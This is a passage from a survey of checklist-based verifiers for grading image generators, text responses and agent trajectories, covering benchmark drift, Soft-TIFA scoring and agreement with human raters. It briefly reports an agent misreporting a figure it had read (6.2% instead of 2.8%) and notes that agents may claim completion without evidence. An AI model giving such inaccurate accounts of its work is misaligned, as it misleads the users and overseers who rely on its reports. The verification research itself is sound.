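A verifier can also become less accurate even if it stays the same. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 short prompts, uses an object detector to find the objects in a picture and CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, to identify their colors, rather than a model that answers questions. When the benchmark came out, it matched human judgement on 83% of pictures, and many developers adopted it as a standard test.

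*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight image models released over three years. For the two oldest models, GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score. For the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. That difference of 17.7 points is much larger than the improvements of two or three points that developers often announce on this benchmark.

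The cause was the detector's training data, COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 2022, but it labelled a good dining table from Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench. As image models improved, their pictures looked less like the detector's training photographs, and false fails became more common. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift.

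The drift hid that the best models had almost solved the benchmark. It also affected comparisons between models, such as Bagel scoring 3.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on GenEval but 5.4 points lower when people judged the images.

### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues used templates to write the 800 prompts in the replacement, GenEval 2. Each prompt has three to ten elements, and every number, description, object and relation counts as one, so "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The same templates produce one question per element, so the checklist covers everything the prompt states.

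The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses more of the verifier's output than a plain "yes" or "no". A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it gives one. Soft-TIFA takes the probability of the right answer, so an item at 0.55 no longer counts the same as an item at 0.99. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the n items, it combines them in two ways:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

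geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The arithmetic mean is a partial-credit score that rises with every element the picture gets right. The geometric mean is closer to a strict pass, because one very low probability pulls down the whole product. Suppose a picture of the bicycles and cows gets 0.95 on six items and 0.1 on the seventh, perhaps because there are only two cows. The arithmetic mean is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.69. A picture with 0.83 on all seven items has the same arithmetic mean but a geometric mean of 0.83, so the geometric mean ranks a picture with a little doubt about every item above one with a single clear failure.

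The geometric mean is still not a strict pass. If one item scores 0.1 and the others 0.95, the picture has failed its prompt, but its geometric mean is 0.45 for a prompt with three elements and 0.76 for one with ten. This helps explain why the geometric scores were higher than the share of pictures that people judged entirely correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures. The arithmetic mean, at 82.8, was much closer to the share of single elements that people accepted, which was 84.4%.

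Kamath and colleagues compared scoring methods by calculating how often each one scored a picture that people judged entirely correct above one that they judged partly or wholly wrong. All four methods in the table used the same verifier, Qwen3-VL. VQAScore, a holistic method, scores a picture by the probability that the verifier answers "yes" to a single question about the whole prompt. The last column covers pictures made from prompts that a language model had expanded with extra detail, a common way to improve results.

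| Method | All prompts | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| TIFA | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

In these results, a list of questions did not always beat a holistic verdict. On the original prompts, the single question did better than both TIFA and the arithmetic mean, and only the geometric mean beat it. The human standard was strict, since one wrong element made a picture incorrect, so a formula that penalizes single failures heavily had an advantage. This fits the theory in the previous section, where partial credit was furthest from a strict target on near misses.

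Checklists may also lose less accuracy as image models change. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with three generations of the Qwen verifier, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore became less accurate on pictures from image models newer than the verifier, while the geometric version of Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy. They suggest that small questions are less sensitive to changes in how pictures look, but warn that Soft-TIFA could drift over a longer period.

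### How newer benchmarks use the questions

Image researchers now use both ideas routinely. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image models, reports both Soft-TIFA means twice, once from the official verifier and once from an unrelated model that answers the same questions. For another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, it applies dependencies between the questions. It also has a model answer four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles. A checklist based only on the prompt can't detect such additions or include requirements the user never stated.

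*GenOlympiad* uses a stricter kind of dependency. A picture that fails any of the easy questions scores zero. A picture that passes them all gets two scores on the hard questions, a strict score and a relaxed score that gives partial credit. For a prompt that asks for 23 dice adding up to 131, the easy questions are whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible, and the hard ones are whether the count and the sum are right. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, had a strict score of 23.9 out of 100 and a relaxed score of 40.0. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures instead, scored 40.5 and 56.1.

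Hu, Bell and Zheng remove a task from a model's results if their system can't place the boxes or lines correctly after repeated attempts. This avoids unreliable verdicts, but models with low strict scores had many more of these placement failures (rank correlation −0.92), so each weak model's score comes from a smaller and perhaps easier set of its own pictures. The true gap between strong and weak models could therefore be larger than the published one.

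### Questions on which people disagree

Better verifiers won't settle every item. In the Davidsonian Scene Graph study, prompts from real users led to questions such as whether a cyberpunk city was "highly detailed" or whether a picture was elegant. PaLI answered "yes" to about 90% of the questions from these prompts for each of the three image models, while people answered "yes" to 44–49%. The raters also disagreed with each other. Some questions required knowledge many of them lacked, such as what counts as the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

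A yes/no item hides this kind of disagreement. If six people out of ten find a picture highly detailed, a majority vote records the same "yes" as if all ten did, and a verifier that always matches the majority will still disagree with four users in ten. A verifier that answers "yes" to nearly every such item is a bigger problem. If four of a prompt's ten items are subjective in this way, a picture can score 0.4 without meeting any of the six visible requirements.

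Cho and colleagues recommend leaving out details that nobody can check by looking. Hu, Bell and Zheng avoid the problem earlier by choosing prompts that don't depend on style, and the templates in GenEval 2 have a similar effect. These choices make the scores more reliable, but people do ask image generators for highly detailed pictures, and a benchmark without such items can't measure whether they get them.

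In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the subjective qualities but change the verifier. Their rubric has 56 criteria, which include aesthetics and creativity as well as faithfulness to the prompt. They object to the common practice of trusting one general-purpose model as the judge, because its biases carry into the scores. Instead, they trained a model on labels from 80 annotators with art-school backgrounds, with at least three independent reviews of each picture. Its rankings correlated at 0.92 with the experts' rankings. This approach replaces "Is this picture elegant?" with a question that can be answered, "Would these annotators find it elegant?", but the person who wrote the prompt may have different taste.

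People can also disagree about a question that has a definite answer. In *HumanVQA*, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that people got wrong. People agreed only 70% of the time on these items, compared with 88% on items that both people and models got right. All eleven strong models correctly answered eighteen items that at most half of the people got right. If a researcher treated the majority vote as the truth on those items, the verifier's correct answers would count as errors.

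## Text: checklist scores compared with human ratings

Instructions for text often leave much of the content open, so researchers have tested text checklists with human raters. Some studies measure whether raters agree more when they answer yes/no questions than when they give grades. Others measure whether a model's checklist score matches a person's overall opinion of the text. Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that the score matches overall opinion, because raters can agree on every question and still reach a score that few readers would give.

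### InFoBench and its pooled ratio

InFoBench has 2,250 questions for its 500 instructions. The 252 easier instructions average fewer than three questions each and the 248 harder ones more than six, so the harder ones supply 69% of the questions. The harder instructions therefore count for more in the pooled ratio that Qin and colleagues report, which weights every question equally.

Pooling can change which system wins. Here are two imaginary systems on the two InFoBench instructions about hotels:

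| System | Questionnaire | Ten reviews | Pooled ratio | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 5/8 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0.81 |
| B | 2/3 | 7/8 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0.77 |

In the published results, Claude 2.1 scored 86.4 overall and Llama 2 70B scored 84.4. Claude was better on the hard set (87.9 against 82.1) and worse on the easy one (82.9 against 89.6). If the two sets counted equally, Llama would lead by about half a point and Claude would drop from third to fifth among the six models. Pooling all the requirements makes sense for someone who wants to know how many a system meets, while averaging makes more sense for someone who cares about each request equally.

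### The reliability test

The agreement figures of 0.53 for questions and 0.28 for grades come from only 50 instructions, with responses from five models. Three experts in language processing graded each response from 1 to 5 and then answered its checklist questions. For each pair of responses, Qin and colleagues used each expert's scores to decide which response was better or whether they tied, then measured how well the experts' verdicts agreed.

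Agreement rose more on the easy instructions (from 0.24 to 0.54) than on the hard ones (from 0.30 to 0.49). That's odd if checklists mainly help with complicated instructions, but each set had only 25 instructions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues always had the experts give the grades before answering the questions, so that the questions wouldn't influence the grades. The experts therefore answered the questions about responses they had already read and judged, and some of the extra agreement could come from that second look. Having half of the experts start with the questions would have shown how much.

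The test also doesn't show that the questions capture what makes a response good. Experts using a checklist all judge the same requirements, so their agreement would probably rise even if the list omitted something important.

Qin and colleagues then treated the experts' majority answers as correct and compared two cheaper sources with them:

| Source | Answers matching the experts | Cost | Time |
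|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% by definition | $1,416 | 24 hours |
| Crowd workers | 84% | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 89% | $19.40 | 1 hour |

The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, so these prices and accuracies are out of date, but the results show how quickly item errors add up. Although GPT-4 got 89% of the items right, its checklist scores gave the same verdict as the experts' on only 59% of pairs. It reversed the winner in just 3% of pairs. In the other 38%, either GPT-4 or the experts had a tie where the other had a winner. Comparing two responses to a hard instruction takes about a dozen answers, and one wrong answer can create or break a tie.

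### Turning "fluency" into questions

A checklist can also replace grades for broad qualities such as fluency. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same list for a given quality on every text of the same kind, so each list is a rubric with yes/no criteria.

People first divide a quality into parts, such as formatting, grammar, completeness and readability for the fluency of summaries. They write a few starting questions, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then adds related questions, such as whether all the sentences are complete, and more detailed ones, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. A filter removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different quality, or where answering yes doesn't mean the text is better. This leaves about 25 questions per quality, and the score is the share answered yes.

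The evaluator model answers several questions at once, which cost less and made no noticeable difference in a pilot test. In its main tests, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) instead has its language models judge one criterion at a time, to limit how much one answer influences another. *Autorubric* also guards against this influence.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 12 evaluator models against G-Eval, a method that asks for one grade per quality. These are some of the rank correlations with human ratings of summaries:

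| Evaluator | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The questions mostly helped evaluators that had graded poorly without them, while the two that already graded well gained little. On a second dataset, made up of chat responses, two evaluators did worse with the questions, including Mistral Small, which fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

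The larger effect was on agreement between evaluators. Across all 12 models, agreement rose from 0.09 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 for chat. Both gains are 0.39, although the published abstract gives an average of 0.45. Agreement among the smallest models was still low, at 0.24 for summaries and 0.17 for chat.

Yes/no answers leave less room for disagreement than a five-point scale, so Lee, Kim and colleagues also reduced G-Eval's grades for summaries to two levels. G-Eval's agreement rose only to 0.11, which means the answer format explains little of the gap. The scope of the questions may explain more, since two models can easily agree that the proper nouns are spelled correctly and still disagree about whether the summary reads well.

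Agreement between models is useful for deciding whether one evaluator can replace another, but it doesn't show that either is accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

The human ratings don't always follow the written criteria. When three people answered the CheckEval questions for 20 summaries, their scores correlated at only 0.69 with the original human grades. The dataset defines fluency as the absence of formatting problems, capitalization errors and ungrammatical sentences that make a text hard to read, but the original raters often went by overall readability instead. A checklist based on the definition will disagree with those raters even if the verifier answers every question correctly.

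Yes/no questions can also lose information. Poor chat responses tended to fail nearly all the questions about whether they used the supplied facts, so they got similar low scores, while G-Eval could still separate bad from very bad. A single yes/no answer about coherence also can't describe a long essay that starts well and becomes incoherent halfway through.

### Instructions with conditions and steps

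Checklist items for text can depend on one another, as they do for images. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions and 5,306 questions that includes conditions and sequences of tasks. One instruction asks for a description of the Mona Lisa, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so the description should be in Chinese.

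Suppose the Chinese description must also name the artist, give the date and stay under a length limit. A response in English could meet all three requirements and score 3/4 if each item counted separately. It would score 0 on ComplexBench, because a "no" on choosing the right branch turns every item in that branch into a "no". Similarly, in a sequence of tasks, the items for a later task depend on those for the task before it.

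Wen and colleagues asked people which of two responses was better, for 500 pairs, and compared their choices with three automatic scores from GPT-4:

| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One grade from 1 to 10 | 0.512 |
| Checklist without the dependency rule | 0.574 |
| Checklist with the dependency rule | 0.614 |

This is more direct evidence for checklists than InFoBench's reliability test because the human raters gave an overall opinion. However, some of the advantage over the single grade probably comes from code. Programs answered the 17% of questions that had exact answers, which raised agreement with people on those questions from 82.0% to 95.4%.

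The dependency rule mattered more here than in the Davidsonian Scene Graph study of images, probably because a text that follows the wrong branch can still be well written and meet most of the other requirements.

The rule can be too harsh for sequences. If an instruction asks for the year of the Mona Lisa and then for its historical background, a response with the wrong year gets no credit for the background, even if the background is accurate and useful. The rule works best when the later task uses the result of the earlier one.

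A model can also choose the right branch by luck. To detect this, Wen and colleagues grouped versions of an instruction that differed only in the condition, such as one with the Mona Lisa and one with a painting of a horse. A model passed a group only if it got a "yes" on every item in every version. When the instructions had nested conditions, GPT-4 passed only 14.9% of the groups.

### When a checklist doesn't help

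The least favorable results come from Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight evaluator models. The tests used 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, where humans had judged which answer was better, and the 250 InFoBench responses that experts had graded from 1 to 5.

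The six kinds of list were a basic version, a shorter one, a longer one, one that GPT-4o had revised, one that followed the prompt of an earlier study, and one that took likely answers into account. For a calculus problem, the basic prompt produced a question about whether the response applied the right rule, while the last kind of list could include a question about whether the final result was 4x + 5.

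Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a checklist was worth using only when the evaluator was unsure. They had each evaluator compare a pair of responses ten times without a checklist, and used the checklist only if the votes were split enough. When the evaluator gave grades instead, they decided based on the spread of the ten scores.

This selective use helped significantly in 20 of the 48 pairwise settings (eight evaluators times six kinds of list) and in none of the 48 grading settings. The successes depended heavily on the evaluator:

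| Evaluator | Kinds of list with a significant gain in pairwise tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 of 6 |
| The other four | 0 of 6 each |

No kind of checklist worked best everywhere. The revised lists were the best for Gemma 2 9B and the worst for GPT-4o, which did better with no list. But for six of the eight evaluators, having no checklist gave the worst pairwise results. So checklists may still have helped in the 28 settings without a significant gain, where choosing when to use one brought no clear benefit.

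These results also contradict InFoBench and CheckEval less than they appear to. In Furuhashi and colleagues' study, the evaluator answered the checklist questions and then gave its own overall verdict or grade, which was used instead of the share of "yes" answers. The evaluator could therefore weigh the answers badly or ignore them. The study tests whether a checklist improves an overall verdict, and a checklist score could still be better than a verdict given with or without a checklist.

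### Are the human ratings to blame?

To find out which checklist items were harmful, Furuhashi and colleagues removed items one at a time and checked whether the evaluator's score moved closer to the human rating. They then read 204 of the items that had reduced agreement the most. More than 85% looked like reasonable questions, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. They concluded that human ratings may be inconsistent, because raters use vague criteria or apply them unevenly.

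This is plausible for the InFoBench grades. The experts agreed only moderately, and the study used the rounded average of their three grades as the correct answer. For example, if the experts grade a response 2, 3 and 4, the "correct" grade is 3, although only one of them chose it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied AI-written descriptions of computer code, found that combined labels like this often make a model appear to match or surpass human raters when those raters disagree.

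Inconsistent raters are a weaker explanation for LLMBar, where people agreed more than 90% of the time. Reasonable questions made up 83% of the harmful items in LLMBar and 90% in InFoBench. If inconsistent ratings were the main cause, that gap should have been much larger.

The evaluator may also explain the harmful items. Furuhashi and colleagues ran this analysis only with Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that could easily answer a good question wrongly or give a minor one too much weight. Random variation probably contributed too, since most items in the wider analysis changed the score very little in either direction. Comparing the model's answer to each harmful item with a person's answer would help separate these explanations, and later benchmarks provide human answers for individual items.

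### Stronger evaluators in 2026

There is good reason to expect the advantage of checklists to shrink as models improve. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) point out in *Prosa* that a holistic grade needs a strong model, because it has to combine many considerations into one number. The CheckEval results fit this, since the evaluators that already graded well gained least from checklists. But tests with newer models suggest that checklists keep their advantage for finding omissions, provided the list contains the right requirements. A list of general-purpose questions can do worse than a holistic verdict.

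*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested both with Claude Sonnet 5.5. People had labelled one dataset of summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a conversation, and one of responses as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general questions for each dataset, and a text had to pass all ten. The last column is the average of the other two, and guessing would score 50% there.

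| Dataset and method | Good texts passed | Bad texts caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, holistic verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 84% |
| Summaries, 3 questions | 86.3% | 77.4% | 82% |
| Summaries, 10 questions | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80% |
| Sourced responses, holistic verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84% |
| Sourced responses, 3 questions | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Sourced responses, 10 questions | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68% |

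The long list failed because some of its questions set a stricter standard than the human annotators had used. One question ruled out any conclusion the source did not directly support, and more than half of the 40 faithful question-answering responses failed it. Answering from several passages usually takes some inference, which the annotators had accepted. The strict pass made this worse. When Sonnet read the same ten requirements as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses.

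A third test used reports on security weaknesses in a simulated computer system. A checklist of six hand-written questions passed about 96% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one. With a holistic verdict, Sonnet passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a planted weakness. Even Opus 5.5 passed 75.0% of those. The prompt hadn't asked the models to check for completeness, and they mostly didn't. However, whoever wrote the questions knew which weaknesses were planted, so the checklist was close to ideal.

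Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, did tell the holistic evaluator to consider completeness. Each model compared an answer with a reference answer. Some of the answers contained only half of the reference's content, and the model was supposed to label them as partial. Zhang also tried splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each one, and splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered them. Splitting the reference is the closest to a checklist, since it produces a list of what should be there. On one of the datasets, the models recognised this many of the half-complete answers:

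| Evaluator | Holistic verdict | Splitting the answer | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 55.5% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 45.5% | 12.5% | 74.5% |

Opus 4.6 had the best holistic results and gained the least from the reference list, but it still gained 25 points. Splitting the answer into claims did badly because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's work as evidence that splitting a judgement into parts isn't always better, but that conclusion needs qualifying because the finding they cite is about splitting the answer.

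The advantage was much smaller on a dataset where the answers were plain lists. The holistic verdict was already more than 99% accurate there, and the reference list added almost nothing.

Zhang's labels also favored the reference list, because the partial answers came from cutting the benchmark's own answers in half. When a model wrote the answers instead, most of the supposedly full ones came out as incomplete under the reference list, but nobody had checked that they were full. An evaluator that treats every detail in the reference as required may be stricter than a person who only wants the main point.

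Neither study repeats InFoBench's comparison on everyday writing instructions. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) says that the differences between holistic and structured evaluation across subject areas are not sufficiently understood. For a request like the ten hotel reviews, a 2026 model may detect a missing summary without being asked about it, but the results on omissions suggest that it is still safer to ask.

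## Agents: checking recorded actions against a task

A verifier can take in a whole picture or a short text at once, but an agent's trajectory can run to hundreds of screenshots. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of computer tasks with a median of 121 steps, and the evidence of whether a requirement was met can be in any step. A verifier given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and on failed tasks) of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

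The agent's own report can also be wrong. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement in image captioning after opening a research paper that gave the figure as 2.8%. An early mistake can also spoil every later step, and sometimes a website blocks an agent that has done nothing wrong.

### One shopping task, item by item

Rosset and colleagues built their Universal Verifier on four principles. Checklist items should be specific and shouldn't overlap. The verifier should score the agent's work separately from judging the result, and it shouldn't lower the work score for obstacles outside the agent's control. It should also consider every screenshot.

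One of their tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. The checklist has three items, and the last one ends at the "critical point", the step in a transaction that an agent shouldn't take without permission. A separate check after the run looks for unrequested actions. Here is the kind of evidence each part needs:

| Item | Evidence for a "yes" | Not enough |
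|---|---|---|
| Identify the best face wash according to either magazine | A screenshot of the magazine's recommendation | The agent's statement that it found one |
| Find that face wash on Amazon | A product page with the same brand and product name | Search results with similar products |
| Take the purchase up to the critical point | A late screenshot of the cart or checkout with the right product | A recorded click on the cart button, which may have failed |
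| Separate check: nothing unrequested | A cart without extra products or services | A correct product page |

The example run has 14 screenshots, and the verifier rates how relevant each one is to each item. It rated the tenth most relevant to identifying the face wash and the fourteenth most relevant to the purchase, so a verifier that looked only at the end of the run would miss the magazine. The agent lost one point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". Partial credit lets the verifier treat this as a small mistake.

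After rating the screenshots, the verifier examines only the most relevant ones for each item. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three items took 65 model calls, 47 of them for the ratings, which a smaller model can do. The verifier also scores the checklist twice, once from the agent's recorded text alone and once with the screenshots. A model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to support a claim the agent had no basis for, so a difference between the two scores is a warning sign.

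### Counting each mistake once

If one checklist item is whether the agent identified the right neighborhood and the next is whether it searched for hotels there, an agent that picks the wrong neighborhood fails both. Rosset and colleagues call this a cascading error. To prevent it, their verifier grades each item on whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that step.

In one task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. It lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth. If the list, the choice and the net worth each counted for one point, the run would score 2/3, instead of the 1/3 it would get if the net worth were also marked wrong.

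The dependency rules for images and text do the opposite, since a "no" there turns every dependent question into a "no". Both approaches make sense, because the dependency rules measure how much of the request the output satisfies, while this score measures how well the agent worked. The user still gets the wrong person's net worth, so the separate verdict on the result has to be a fail, even though the agent earns two thirds of the credit for its work.

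Some checklist items apply only in certain circumstances. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or for a statement that there were no flights on the dates given. There were flights, and the agent earned only one of the four points for the seat price, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the verifier would have left that item out of both the points earned and the points possible, and full marks on the other two items would have given 9/9.

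A checklist item that the user never asked for can also change the result. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the checklist added three such items, including one for ticket information. They lowered the score from 5/6 to 5/9. With a pass mark of 0.8, the same run went from a success to a failure.

An agent also loses no points on the work score for obstacles such as a sold-out product, a site that is down or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out). It does lose points for choosing the wrong product, giving up after a single attempt or buying a substitute without saying so. A blocked agent must report the obstacle clearly to earn full credit.

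### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues made CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 trajectories from the small web agent Fara-7B, to compare verifiers with people. Their own staff labelled 140 of the trajectories, and at least two contractors labelled each of the other 106. Both groups judged how well the agent had worked and whether it had completed the task.

The table shows agreement on whether the agent completed the task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WebVoyager is an older verifier that gives an overall verdict based on the screenshots and the agent's final answer. In each pair of figures, the first is agreement with the staff's labels and the second is agreement with the contractors' labels.

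| Verifier | Model | Agreement | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

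The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. Its lead isn't due entirely to the stronger model, because the other two verifiers still did worse with the same model. However, the staff's 140 trajectories also guided 32 rounds of design changes, so 0.64 may be too high.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For task completion, this depends on which of the contractors' judgements are used. The contractors judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and the agreement of 0.58 comes from their second judgements. With their first judgements, agreement was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the contractors, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had called successful. The conclusion is better supported for how well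 the agent worked, where the verifier's agreement with the first judgements was 0.43 and the contractors' agreement with each other was between 0.36 and 0.45.

The contractors changed 34 of their verdicts on task completion after seeing the verifier's reasoning, 33 of them toward the verifier's view. Some changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and the contractor had overlooked a cheaper one in the agent's search results. But people may also defer to a confident explanation. An experiment could measure this by showing some contractors deliberately wrong verdicts. Until then, the fair figure is probably between 0.39 and 0.58.

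An agent's published results can depend heavily on the choice of verifier. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B succeeded in 74.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. If the Universal Verifier's error rates on WebVoyager were the same as those measured against the contractors' labels, the true success rate would be about 49%.

### Tying items to quotations and logs

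*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* uses stricter rules for what may go on the list and what counts as evidence. Its agents work with files and software tools, and every task comes with official tests of the result. A model writes the checklist from the instruction and these tests before seeing any run. Each item must quote the instruction word for word, and a script rejects any item whose quotation isn't in the instruction or that refers to a test that doesn't exist. This produced 713 items across 87 tasks, and the official tests cover 82.3% of the items.

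A second model then answers the items from the log of the run. Only tool output and file contents count as evidence, so an agent can't get a "yes" just by saying it has finished. To test whether the answers depended on the evidence, the researchers took 218 items that the verifier had passed and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible wrong value. The verifier changed its answer to "no" for 73.5% of them and abstained on another 4.6%. It still answered "yes" for the remaining 22%, a high rate for a method designed to rely on evidence.

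The answers to individual checklist items can show where a failed run went wrong. In one task, the agent had to publish a software package on a local server. It got the package's name, version, import and function right but never built the package or started the server. The official result was a fail, while the checklist score was 4/6, with the two missing steps identified.

Five people rated the progress of 96 runs from 12 tasks, comparing runs on the same task. They did this before seeing the checklists and without knowing the scores or official results. TICK, in the table, is an earlier method that also writes a new checklist for each instruction.

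| Scoring method | Agreement with people's preferences | Correlation with progress ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded checklist | 0.730 | 0.38 |
| TICK | 0.691 | 0.16 |
| Holistic verdict | 0.613 | 0.22 |
| Generic checklist | 0.569 | 0.13 |

The generic checklist, which asked the same five questions about every task, did worse than having no checklist. The study didn't isolate the cause, but the questions were probably too general and too few. Two attempts at the same task often differ in a detail specific to that task, such as which spreadsheet column the agent added up. A holistic verifier can consider that detail, but a checklist score ignores it if no question covers it. With only five questions, one doubtful answer can also decide which run scores higher. Asgari and colleagues' general questions about text also did worse than a holistic verdict on some data.

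These results come from only 12 tasks, and because of ties and missing scores, each method was compared with people on a slightly different set of pairs. On a much larger set of runs, a run that officially succeeded scored above one that failed about 69% of the time with the grounded checklist, 62% with the holistic verdict and 61% with the generic list. So the evidence for writing a list for each task is stronger than the evidence that a generic list is harmful.

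Even with a good checklist, a verifier can't find evidence that isn't in the log. People who saw only the logs gave an average of 8.86 out of 10 to runs that passed the official test and 7.88 to runs that failed it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the verifier abstained on 42.1% of the items. It gave the successful and failed runs the same score in 58 of 74 pairs.

### The whole record or one screenshot at a time

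A verifier could avoid reading long records by judging each step separately. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, all filled with one fictional user's data. Four people graded 1,094 items from 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 Mini then judged the same items in two ways. In one, it read the whole run. In the other, it judged each step without seeing the rest, and an item counted as met if any step earned a "yes".

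| | Whole run | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Items classified as people did | 86% | 81% |
| False passes | 79 | 188 |
| False fails | 69 | About 20 |

People judged about a third of the items unmet. The whole-run verifier therefore passed roughly 22% of the unmet items, and the step-by-step verifier roughly 52%. One reason for the difference is that the step-by-step verifier can make a mistake at every step. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly passing an unmet item at each step, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly pass the item within 50 steps about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). It also never withdraws a "yes", so it still gives credit for an alarm that the agent set and later deleted by accident.

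Even when the verifier read the whole run, it still made errors on items that required interpretation. It agreed with people on all 27 items about tapping or selecting something but disagreed on 15.1% of the items about what the agent reported. The larger GPT-5.4 agreed with people about whole tasks less than GPT-5.4 Mini did (0.51 against 0.77), mainly because it rejected 27 runs that people had accepted. Only one person graded each run, so it isn't clear how many of these disagreements would also arise between two people.

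*MyPCBench* also uses the whole record but makes a separate call for each item. Its 184 tasks take place on a Linux desktop. The verifier must answer "no" if the agent later undid a correct result or if an obstacle prevented it from meeting the item. An agent blocked by a login page would therefore fail the item, although the login page would not lower its work score under Rosset and colleagues' method.

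Making a separate call for each item means sending the same screenshots to the verifier repeatedly. With an average of 6.5 items and up to 100 screenshots, that can total 650 screenshots for one run. Jang and colleagues' method sends at most 51 because it judges all the items in one call. *MyPCBench* relies on an audit of an earlier benchmark, Odysseys, for evidence that its approach matches human judgement.

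In these results too, one mistake can cause several failed items. An agent that never opens a required app fails every item about that app, and 323 failed items were attributed to skipped apps. Because failures cluster in this way, more runs have no failures than if each item failed independently. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average partial-credit score of 81.8% and met every item in 55.4% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have met every item in only about 27% of them.

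### Letting the verifier search

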